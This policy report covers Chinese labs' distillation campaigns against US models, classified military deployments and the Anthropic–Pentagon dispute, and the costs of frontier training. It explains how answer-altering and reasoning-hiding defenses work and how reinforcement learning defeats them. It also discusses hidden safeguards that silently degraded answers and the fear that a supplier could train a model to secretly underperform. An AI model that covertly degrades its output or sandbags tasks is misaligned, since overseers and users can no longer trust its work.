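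Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite ranking. In almost all of their tests, reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone. Their teacher had at most 14 billion weights, far fewer than R1, which may explain the difference. They got the best results by distilling first and then adding reinforcement learning. Distillation increased the number of problems a student could solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then taught it to solve them more reliably. A rival wanting the best model would therefore probably do both.

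### The campaigns that companies disclosed

OpenAI began to raise concerns privately soon after R1 came out, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026 it told a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American models. According to the memo, quoted in The News, accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had hidden where their requests came from and collected answers automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

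Whether R1 was a copy is disputed. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told Congress in April that DeepSeek had created it through a distillation attack. His testimony cites DeepSeek's own paper on its use of outside data, though he does not call this an admission. DeepSeek's researchers had told reviewers at *Nature*, which published the paper in 2025, that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI. They acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages, some of which contain AI-written text.

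Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of running a larger campaign through almost 25,000 accounts from April 22 to June 5, Euronext reported. Alibaba did not immediately respond. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American technology and security think tank SCSP, compares the four cases.

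| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, inoffensive replies on topics China censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, image recognition |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning over long tasks |

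These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified them. As evidence, Anthropic said that details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. The companies had spread their requests over many accounts and resellers, partly because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

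Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Copying can therefore begin almost as soon as a model goes on sale, although collecting enough answers and training on them takes longer.

By September the list of labs had grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. ThePrint reported that the report counted seven China-based labs, including the phone maker Xiaomi.

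### What Washington did about it

American law gave the government few ways to stop distillation. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, but breaking those terms is not a crime in itself, and distillation is legal. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in *Fortune* that export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation either.

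US officials therefore began with warnings. In April 2026 President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China and others of industrial-scale distillation. According to ASIS International, he warned that distillers could release products that matched American ones on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

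In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026), published a joint advisory about the copying. They named six companies and said these had extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies advised American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers.

The advisory's timeline is unclear. It says DeepSeek copied from a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Those two models cannot have helped train the original R1, which was released in January 2025. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 later that year, so the agencies may mean the newer versions.

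China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson said that American companies also use distillation, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

Some people expected the United States to put the Chinese companies on its Entity List, which would require American suppliers to get licenses before exporting to them. It had not done so by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses aimed at limiting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centers abroad. The rule does not mention answers from AI models, but chips are easier to control than answers, and a company that has collected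 answers still needs chips to train on them.

### Hiding the reasoning

Most companies now hide their models' full reasoning and show customers a summary. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) shows why with an experiment that trained small student models on different versions of the same teacher model's output, then tested them on school math problems.

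| What the student trained on | Llama, 3 billion weights | Qwen, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 57.7% | 74.9% |
| Reasoning rewritten to hinder copying | 8.6% | 13.6% |
| Final answer only | 5.2% | 6.1% |

A student model trained only on a teacher's final answers learns to give a number without working through the steps, which rarely works for a problem with several steps. Missing the teacher's reasoning does less harm on other tasks. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student that learned to operate websites succeeded 41.5% of the time after training on a teacher's actions and reasoning, and 33.6% after training on the actions alone. The actions show the student much of what to do, and a company cannot hide them from the customer who asked for them.

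Summaries protect much less than these figures suggest. Javaheri and colleagues used a weak model to expand summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 into approximate reasoning, then trained a small student model on the result. They had also obtained the full hidden reasoning of the Claude and GPT models for comparison. For these models, students trained on expanded summaries ended up about as good as students trained on the full reasoning. In a similar test on open models, the student trained on expanded summaries did worse at first but was about as good after reinforcement learning.

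The student model had only 3 billion weights and the tests covered only math, so the result may not hold for frontier models. But the reason for it applies more widely. A summary that is useful to a customer also shows a student model which steps to take, and the student can then learn the details through reinforcement learning. Earlier studies of defenses, including those by AI companies, stopped before the reinforcement learning stage, so they made the defenses look stronger than they are.

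Anthropic also encrypts Claude's full reasoning. Its API returns the encrypted reasoning to the customer, who sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue. Some users had found a way to make Claude reveal the reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now rejects encrypted reasoning if the customer has changed the earlier conversation. The rule applies to accounts opened since August 31, 2026, and to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2. It inconveniences some honest customers whose software shortens long conversations. It should make full reasoning harder to collect, but it does not limit what rivals can learn from the summaries.

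### Altering the answers

Another defense is to change the teacher's text so that people can still use it but student models learn poorly from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method, which uses two copies of a small model as stand-ins for the unknown student. One copy is normal, and the other has its weights shifted slightly in the direction that makes it worse at math. If the worsened copy assigns a token a higher probability than the normal copy does, training on that token would probably harm a student.

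The teacher then chooses its next token with a probability proportional to

exp(log p(x) / τ + λ · Δ(x))

Here p(x) is the teacher's usual probability, τ (the temperature) controls how random its choices are, Δ(x) is the estimated harm to a student, and λ sets how much that harm counts. Suppose τ is 1, λ is 0.5, and the teacher is choosing between three ways to continue a solution.

| Token | Usual probability | Estimated harm, Δ | New probability |
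|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | −1 | 38% |
| B | 30% | +1 | 52% |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10% |

The teacher now picks B most often. B was already a reasonable choice, so the solution may still be correct, but a student that copies many such choices gets worse.

In Savani and colleagues' tests, the teacher model still answered 70% of math questions correctly, while student models trained on its text did worse than before training. Simply making the teacher's answers more random harmed the students as much only when the teacher's own accuracy fell to 20%.

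Customers would still notice the method's effect on the text. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) finds that the method could fill the reasoning with broken fragments and mixed languages, even when the final answer was right, and proposes a way to keep the text cleaner. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) suggests disrupting only the most influential sentences, because student models come to rely on the same sentences as their teachers.

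Reinforcement learning undoes much of this protection too. Javaheri and colleagues tested three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained at the two lower strengths almost caught up with a student trained on unaltered answers. They also did better than a student that had skipped distillation, so the altered answers still helped them. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, mostly because the teacher had become so bad. No company could sell that model, and even a 10% loss would send customers to a competitor.

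Altered answers also make honest customers distrust the product. In June 2026 Anthropic apologized for safeguards in its new Claude Fable 5 model that could weaken answers without telling the user. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, these hidden safeguards covered requests about developing frontier models, while the model handled suspected distillation openly by passing the request to a weaker model. Anthropic's announcement supports this account, although WinBuzzer (2026) described the hidden safeguards as a defense against distillation. Complaints persuaded Anthropic to make the safeguards visible. Three months later, the security agencies recommended subtle changes to answers. Any company that follows their advice risks the same reaction when it wrongly suspects a researcher.

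Refusing a narrow group of requests seems to work better. Fable 5 refused to answer certain cybersecurity questions, which reportedly defeated a rival's attempt to use it to improve another model's hacking skills. A company can do this for a few dangerous subjects but not for programming, which rivals want most and customers pay for.

### Finding the accounts

A company can also look for groups of accounts that send similar requests. Anthropic says a request that seems harmless alone becomes suspicious when thousands of variations arrive from coordinated accounts. It has built software to detect such patterns and strengthened identity checks for the types of account that copiers abused most. Javaheri and colleagues think this approach is more promising than changing individual answers, but they found no public evidence that anyone can yet do it fast enough to stop a campaign before it has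 collected much data.

A cap on each account's daily use would not have helped much. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges, spread evenly over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, come to about 26 per account per day. A programmer using an AI coding tool can send more than that in an afternoon. The accounts were probably busier for shorter periods, since Anthropic would have closed some of them before the 45 days were up, but a cap low enough to catch them would still drive away legitimate customers.

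Stricter identity checks would make each account more expensive to replace, but they would also make it harder for honest people to sign up, and resellers may not check their customers as carefully as the AI company does. A government service for a few thousand vetted officials would have far less trouble because it would know who each user was and roughly what their work required.

Some signs suggest that the defenses are slowing rivals down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.AI had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The report is consistent with the experiments, which show that a determined rival can overcome particular defenses but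 not that it can do so without delay or expense. However, the explanation comes from one anonymous source, and a company that is behind schedule might prefer to blame its rivals.

### How much rivals owe to copying

One American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, and the September advisory calls it the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' work. Two people familiar with those companies disagreed, saying it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

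The history of the gap supports the second view. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability score. By SCSP's reading of Epoch's chart, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and 3 behind when R1 appeared in January 2025. The agencies date the copying campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before the activity they describe. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while several of the campaigns were under way. Some earlier copying may have gone undetected, and the gap might have grown faster without the campaigns. SCSP warns that these scores cannot separate copied progress from original work.

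Kimi K3 is the best recent test. Moonshot announced it on July 16, 2026, as an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights) with 2.8 trillion weights. It scored 158 on Epoch's scale, 5 points below Claude Fable 5. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 on 30. Companies choose which benchmarks to publish, so Epoch's broader score is the better guide.

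The security agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June, which left Moonshot at most about six weeks to use it. Moonshot could hardly have trained a model of that size from scratch in that time, so the Fable data probably affected only the final stages of training. Older Claude models could have contributed earlier. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, said K3's results seemed "impossible to explain through distillation alone," according to The Decoder. The newsletter Interconnects called K3 clearly the strongest open model ever released and suggested that copying had contributed relatively little, at most.

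The amounts of text support the same conclusion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, whereas the agencies count the copied text in billions of tokens. A few billion tokens of good examples don't help a model much unless its base model is already capable, as the early imitators of ChatGPT discovered. Those examples may still be far more useful per token than web pages, especially for skills such as operating software tools, where good demonstrations are scarce.

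However, some companies stay close to the leaders with far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Published research and clever engineering explain some of the smaller companies' efficiency, and copying probably does too. A reasonable guess is that distillation saves these companies months of work on particular skills, but that they build most of the underlying model themselves.

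At the end of 2026, American companies were making copying harder. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* noted that the chip rule arrived at almost the same time, so the period is not as clean a test as it might have been. Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of every six months, if it loses all its overseas computing. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, it will be difficult to tell which restriction caused the slowdown.

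Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 (*Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*, shared by gmays). Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, thought K3 matched the best public models of early 2026 in coding sessions, which would put it about four to six months behind. K3 was also the best open-weight model at the time, so open-weight models trailed closed ones by about the same amount. These comparisons leave out American companies' unreleased models. K3's 5-point deficit is also already out of date, because Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

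### What answers give away

This kind of copying doesn't reveal the original model's weights. A distilled student model has its own weights, usually fewer of them, and the rival must supply its own chips and base model. The training methods mostly stay secret too, so the rival will have to copy again when the next version comes out.

The abilities that customers pay for are much harder to keep secret. A rival can collect examples of them from the first day of sale, and distillation combined with reinforcement learning works especially well for skills with checkable results, such as math and programming. Hiding the model's reasoning slows the rival but does not keep the skill secret, because useful answers have to contain most of what a student model needs to learn it. If the rival then publishes the student model's weights, as Moonshot did with K3, nobody can take the copied skill back. The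 student model may also lack the original model's safeguards against misuse.

An ability that the public model lacks, or reliably refuses to use, can stay secret for longer because rivals have no answers to copy. A government could let a company sell a model that writes excellent software while keeping for itself a version that can break into networks. However, the two skills overlap, so a rival that copies the programming ability may be able to develop the hacking ability with its own reinforcement learning.

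## Commercial models enter classified networks, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, US military and intelligence agencies have run commercial AI models on classified networks, even though rivals could copy those models. The companies have kept selling the same models, or closely related ones, to the public.

In 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 into a cloud with no internet connection, for use by intelligence agencies. In 2025 OpenAI supplied model weights for Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. More is known about Anthropic's models because of a lawsuit. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a line of models for national security work. Anthropic also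 obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The Pentagon then looked for more suppliers and fewer restrictions. In February 2026 its technology chief, Emil Michael, told executives that the Pentagon wanted their models on both unclassified and classified systems, according to Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*. On May 1 it announced deals with companies including Nvidia, Google and SpaceX for its classified networks (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*). The military was already using such models in combat. Engadget noted reports that Claude had been used in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in the attack on Iran.

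### How an isolated copy works

Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. If the model passes, the Pentagon approves it for use.

From then on the copy's weights do not change, even when an analyst asks it to summarize a secret report. The secrets are in the prompts and answers, which stay on the classified network. Anthropic cannot read them, and it cannot alter the copy or shut it down.

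Anthropic also has less control over how people use Claude Gov. Commercial Claude runs alongside software that looks for harmful requests and can intervene. Claude Gov's version of that software only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The remaining safeguards are the model's own training and a usage policy that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce.

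Agencies have a good reason to want a separate version of a commercial model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had to work with the government and outside partners to fix this.

AI models are harder to support on a classified network. When a public model makes a strange mistake, the company can often study the conversation, but on a classified network it learns only what officials choose to tell it, unless some of its own staff have clearances and work there.

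### How far the copy lags

To correct Claude Gov, Anthropic has to train a full replacement rather than issue a small patch. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test the new model from the beginning.

How far a classified network lags behind the public version depends on how long delivery and testing take compared with the time between releases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company releases a public model every three months, and that delivering and testing a classified copy takes four. The classified network would be one version behind two-thirds of the time and two versions behind the rest. If delivery and testing took one month, the network would have the latest version two-thirds of the time.

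The White House acknowledged a gap in June 2026, when it told agencies to speed up their purchasing so that national security staff could have models as capable as the public's. This gap is the reverse of lagged release, because the public gets the better model first. There have been exceptions, such as Mythos, a model that Anthropic made available to some agencies in the spring of 2026 but was not selling to the general public.

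### Anthropic and the Pentagon fall out

Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for the public. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, during talks about a new military platform, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

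Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control, since a mistake could be so grave. Anthropic also argued that AI makes it possible to surveil Americans in ways that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that elected leaders and military commanders, not a company, decide how to fight within the law. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the Pentagon's objection is serious, because a commander may have no time to make the call. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later said operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not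 a tech company," MeriTalk reported.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened either to designate the company a "supply chain risk," which would shut it out of military work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

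Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the military and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on March 3.

The ban on contractors also threatened Anthropic's commercial business. The company estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. A company that sells to both the military and the public can therefore lose public sales in a dispute with the military.

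### Two courts disagree

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it publicly, which violated the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, and Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet that definition. She noted that on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

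The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend the designation Hegseth had made under a federal purchasing law (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges gave more weight to the military's need to manage its AI supply during a war than to one company's financial losses (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). They were divided at the hearing in May. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box," while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

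On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon, with Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform some national security tasks. The Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in Pentagon work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

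On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because that court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

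At first, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it lacked the access to do so, and the government produced no contrary evidence. By the summer, government lawyers said their real concern was that Anthropic might secretly train a future version to hold back.

That fear is harder to dismiss, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and a model that failed only in rare circumstances might pass. But any supplier could build such a model, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was technically no riskier than other black-box models. The argument against Anthropic in particular therefore depends on whether officials had good reason to distrust the company. A clash over contract terms and some public criticism seem like weak evidence that it would sabotage its own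 product.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on the same day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company has the same two limits as Anthropic and a third on high-stakes automated decisions, but that it protects them differently.

| | Claude Gov before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement |
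|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On the platforms of Anthropic's partners | Only in the cloud, not on devices in the field |
| Software that checks requests | Records scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot block anything | OpenAI runs and updates it |
| Permitted uses | Those in a usage policy, with two firm prohibitions | "All lawful purposes," with clauses on surveillance and weapons |
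| Company staff | Respond to feedback but cannot see prompts | Cleared engineers and safety researchers take part |

OpenAI argues that these terms make its limits easier to enforce, because its own software and staff can check how the military uses the model. It also says that running the model only in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. A drone that has to fight without a radio link would need one, but a drone with a good connection could receive instructions from a model in a data center.

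The contract is less strict than the phrase "red line" suggests. It bars the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, but the Pentagon writes its own policy and could relax it. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. However, the published clause gives a date only for the directive on testing such weapons, not for the policies that require human control.

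After the first announcement, the two sides added a clause against deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from commercial brokers. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater."

OpenAI opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the Pentagon to offer the terms of OpenAI's agreement to every AI company. That agreement is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's original complaint that Anthropic might interfere with a model during an operation, which Anthropic had no means of doing. OpenAI can update the software that checks requests even while the military is using the model, so it has more technical control than Anthropic did. The Pentagon may have accepted this because OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes"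 in principle, or because it trusted OpenAI more.

### New rules for suppliers

In June 2026 President Trump set government-wide terms for such contracts in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. An isolated copy like Claude Gov already seems to meet this condition, but OpenAI might need permission before tightening its filters.

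Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law allows. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year for important work. *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, highlights the phrase "pattern of conduct," which is the test for ending a contract. The phrase is vague enough that a company might not know whether insisting on its usage policy would count.

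The memorandum orders a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, which makes the undated clause in OpenAI's contract more important. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does require agencies to follow privacy law and forbids unlawful surveillance, but this does not address Anthropic's complaint that surveillance could be lawful and still go too far.

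The memorandum calls for models from several suppliers so that the military depends less on any one company. It also calls for a plan to build computing centers secure enough for classified work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum supports an executive order that Trump signed three days earlier, which set up voluntary government testing of new models.

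### Training on secrets

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon also wants to train military copies of the models on classified material, not just let them read it. The Decoder reported that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data and would first test the training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

Training could teach a model things that are hard to fit into a prompt. For example, a model trained on thousands of labeled images of a certain missile launcher may learn to recognize it under camouflage. The improvement then applies to every later question, so analysts don't have to supply the examples again.

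The disadvantage is that the trained copy would probably be classified, so it could not return to the company's public servers. The company also could not freely train a public model on the copy's answers, since they might contain the same secrets. Officials might clear a general lesson about which training methods worked, but the public product would gain little else.

The military copy would also go out of date. When the company released a better model of a different size or design, the Pentagon could not transfer the improvements from classified training directly from the old weights to the new ones, so it would have to repeat that training. If public models were improving quickly, the newest one might outperform an older one trained on classified data, except on tasks where the classified examples made a large difference.

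Experts consider leaks to staff without the right clearance harder to prevent than leaks to the public internet, according to daily.dev's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, a summary of the MIT Technology Review article. When a model only reads documents, ordinary software can check the user's clearance and leave out anything that person may not see. Once the model has learned from those documents, the software can no longer leave them out. The Pentagon could train a separate copy for each group of users, but it would have to update many copies. NSPM-11 makes this harder by directing agencies to start exchanging data and models across separate secure networks.

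For many tasks, giving the model secret documents as needed is therefore safer than training it on them. Training makes most sense for a narrow skill, such as reading radar images, when every user is allowed to see all the training data.

### Secret use of a model that is not secret

These deployments are good evidence that a government can use a commercial model in secret. The company need not know what officials ask, and the public service can continue as before. But if the model is also sold to the public, a spy who wanted its weights would have no reason to break into a Top Secret facility, because the same weights would be on commercial servers with much weaker protection.

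Claude Gov is a partial exception, since ordinary customers do not use it. Its weights could stay secret if Anthropic trained and stored them somewhere as secure as the network they were deployed on. Even then, a thief who stole the commercial Claude would probably get most of the same abilities. The thief would have much reason to steal the secret model only if it had learned something important from classified data or had no close public counterpart.

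NSPM-11 directs agencies to help willing companies vet their staff, secure their data centers and stop rivals from copying their models' answers. This help is voluntary, and it doesn't make the companies' models classified. Foreign militaries can also install an open-weight model on their own closed networks, as the Pentagon has done, and no American company could see how they used it or cut off their access.

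## Customers pay for frontier training, 2022 to 2026

The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's customers were paying it nearly that much every day. Military contracts therefore cover very little of the cost of building frontier models, and a government that took such a model off the market would have to replace the money customers now pay.

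### Revenue, losses and who covered the gap

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic began selling access to Claude a few months later. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its initial public offering (Parekh, 2026, in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*). Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

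OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and Parekh expects its stock offering in 2027, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, so customers covered about 38% of its costs. Nearly half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

Benjamin Todd estimated in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year, so OpenAI's was probably more than $30 billion.

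The companies' headline losses are misleading. Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge. The company had borrowed money through notes that investors could exchange for shares, and it had to record a loss as those notes became more valuable. A similar charge made up $34 billion of its $42 billion loss in 2025, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

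Anthropic's operating results, which leave out such charges, were close to break-even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long-term contracts, and on $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

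Investors had put $141.1 billion into Anthropic by the middle of 2026. Parekh counts $131.7 billion still held in cash and short-term investments, while *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $122 billion. Anthropic had therefore used $9–19 billion of investors' money, compared with about $21 billion of revenue since the start of 2023. The comparison is rough because it ignores the timing of payments and the shares that staff received as pay, but it suggests that customers have covered at least half of Anthropic's spending.

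### One training run is a small part of the bill

The cost of a frontier model can mean the cost of the final training run, of all the computing used for research, or of the computing used to answer customers.

The final training run can take surprisingly little compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He said better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent progress.

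If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, close to what Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates Anthropic paid in 2024, the run would cost about $140 million. Anthropic spent that much on computing every two or three days in the second quarter of 2026.

Research costs far more than any single training run because the company also pays for experiments, failed attempts and models it never sells. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Epoch calls these figures somewhat speculative, since they rest on press reports from before the prospectus.

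Anthropic's costs in the first half of 2026 included $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research, according to Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. They describe the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure, but it must include something else, probably researchers' pay, because Anthropic's computing and infrastructure for all purposes cost only $8.9 billion, according to Rowan (2026), in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*. Subtracting the $2.4 billion for serving customers leaves about $6.5 billion for computing, most of it presumably for research.

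A government that already had the methods, chips and data could therefore train a model like these for a tiny fraction of Anthropic's budget, most of which goes toward research on improving the next model.

### A replacement budget

If the government classified all of Anthropic's frontier models, ended the company's public sales and paid for its research to continue, the research would cost about $35 billion a year. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026 were $17.5 billion. Without the donation charges they were $15.5 billion, or $62 billion a year. The estimate assumes that research still makes up 57% of operating expenses, as it did in the first half of the year. Guarded sites, security staff and lost efficiency might add 25%, which is only a guess, and would bring the total to $44 billion.

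| What the government pays for | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Research at the rate of early 2026 | $19 billion |
| Research at the third-quarter rate | $35 billion |
| The same research, plus 25% for security | $44 billion |
| All the revenue the company would lose | $68 billion |

The last row is what it would take to keep the company's income the same, though the company would save the cost of serving customers.

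| Program | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $37 billion in total, in today's dollars |
| Energy Department's nuclear weapons programs, fiscal 2025 | $19 billion a year |
| All US nuclear forces, average for 2025–2034 | $95 billion a year |
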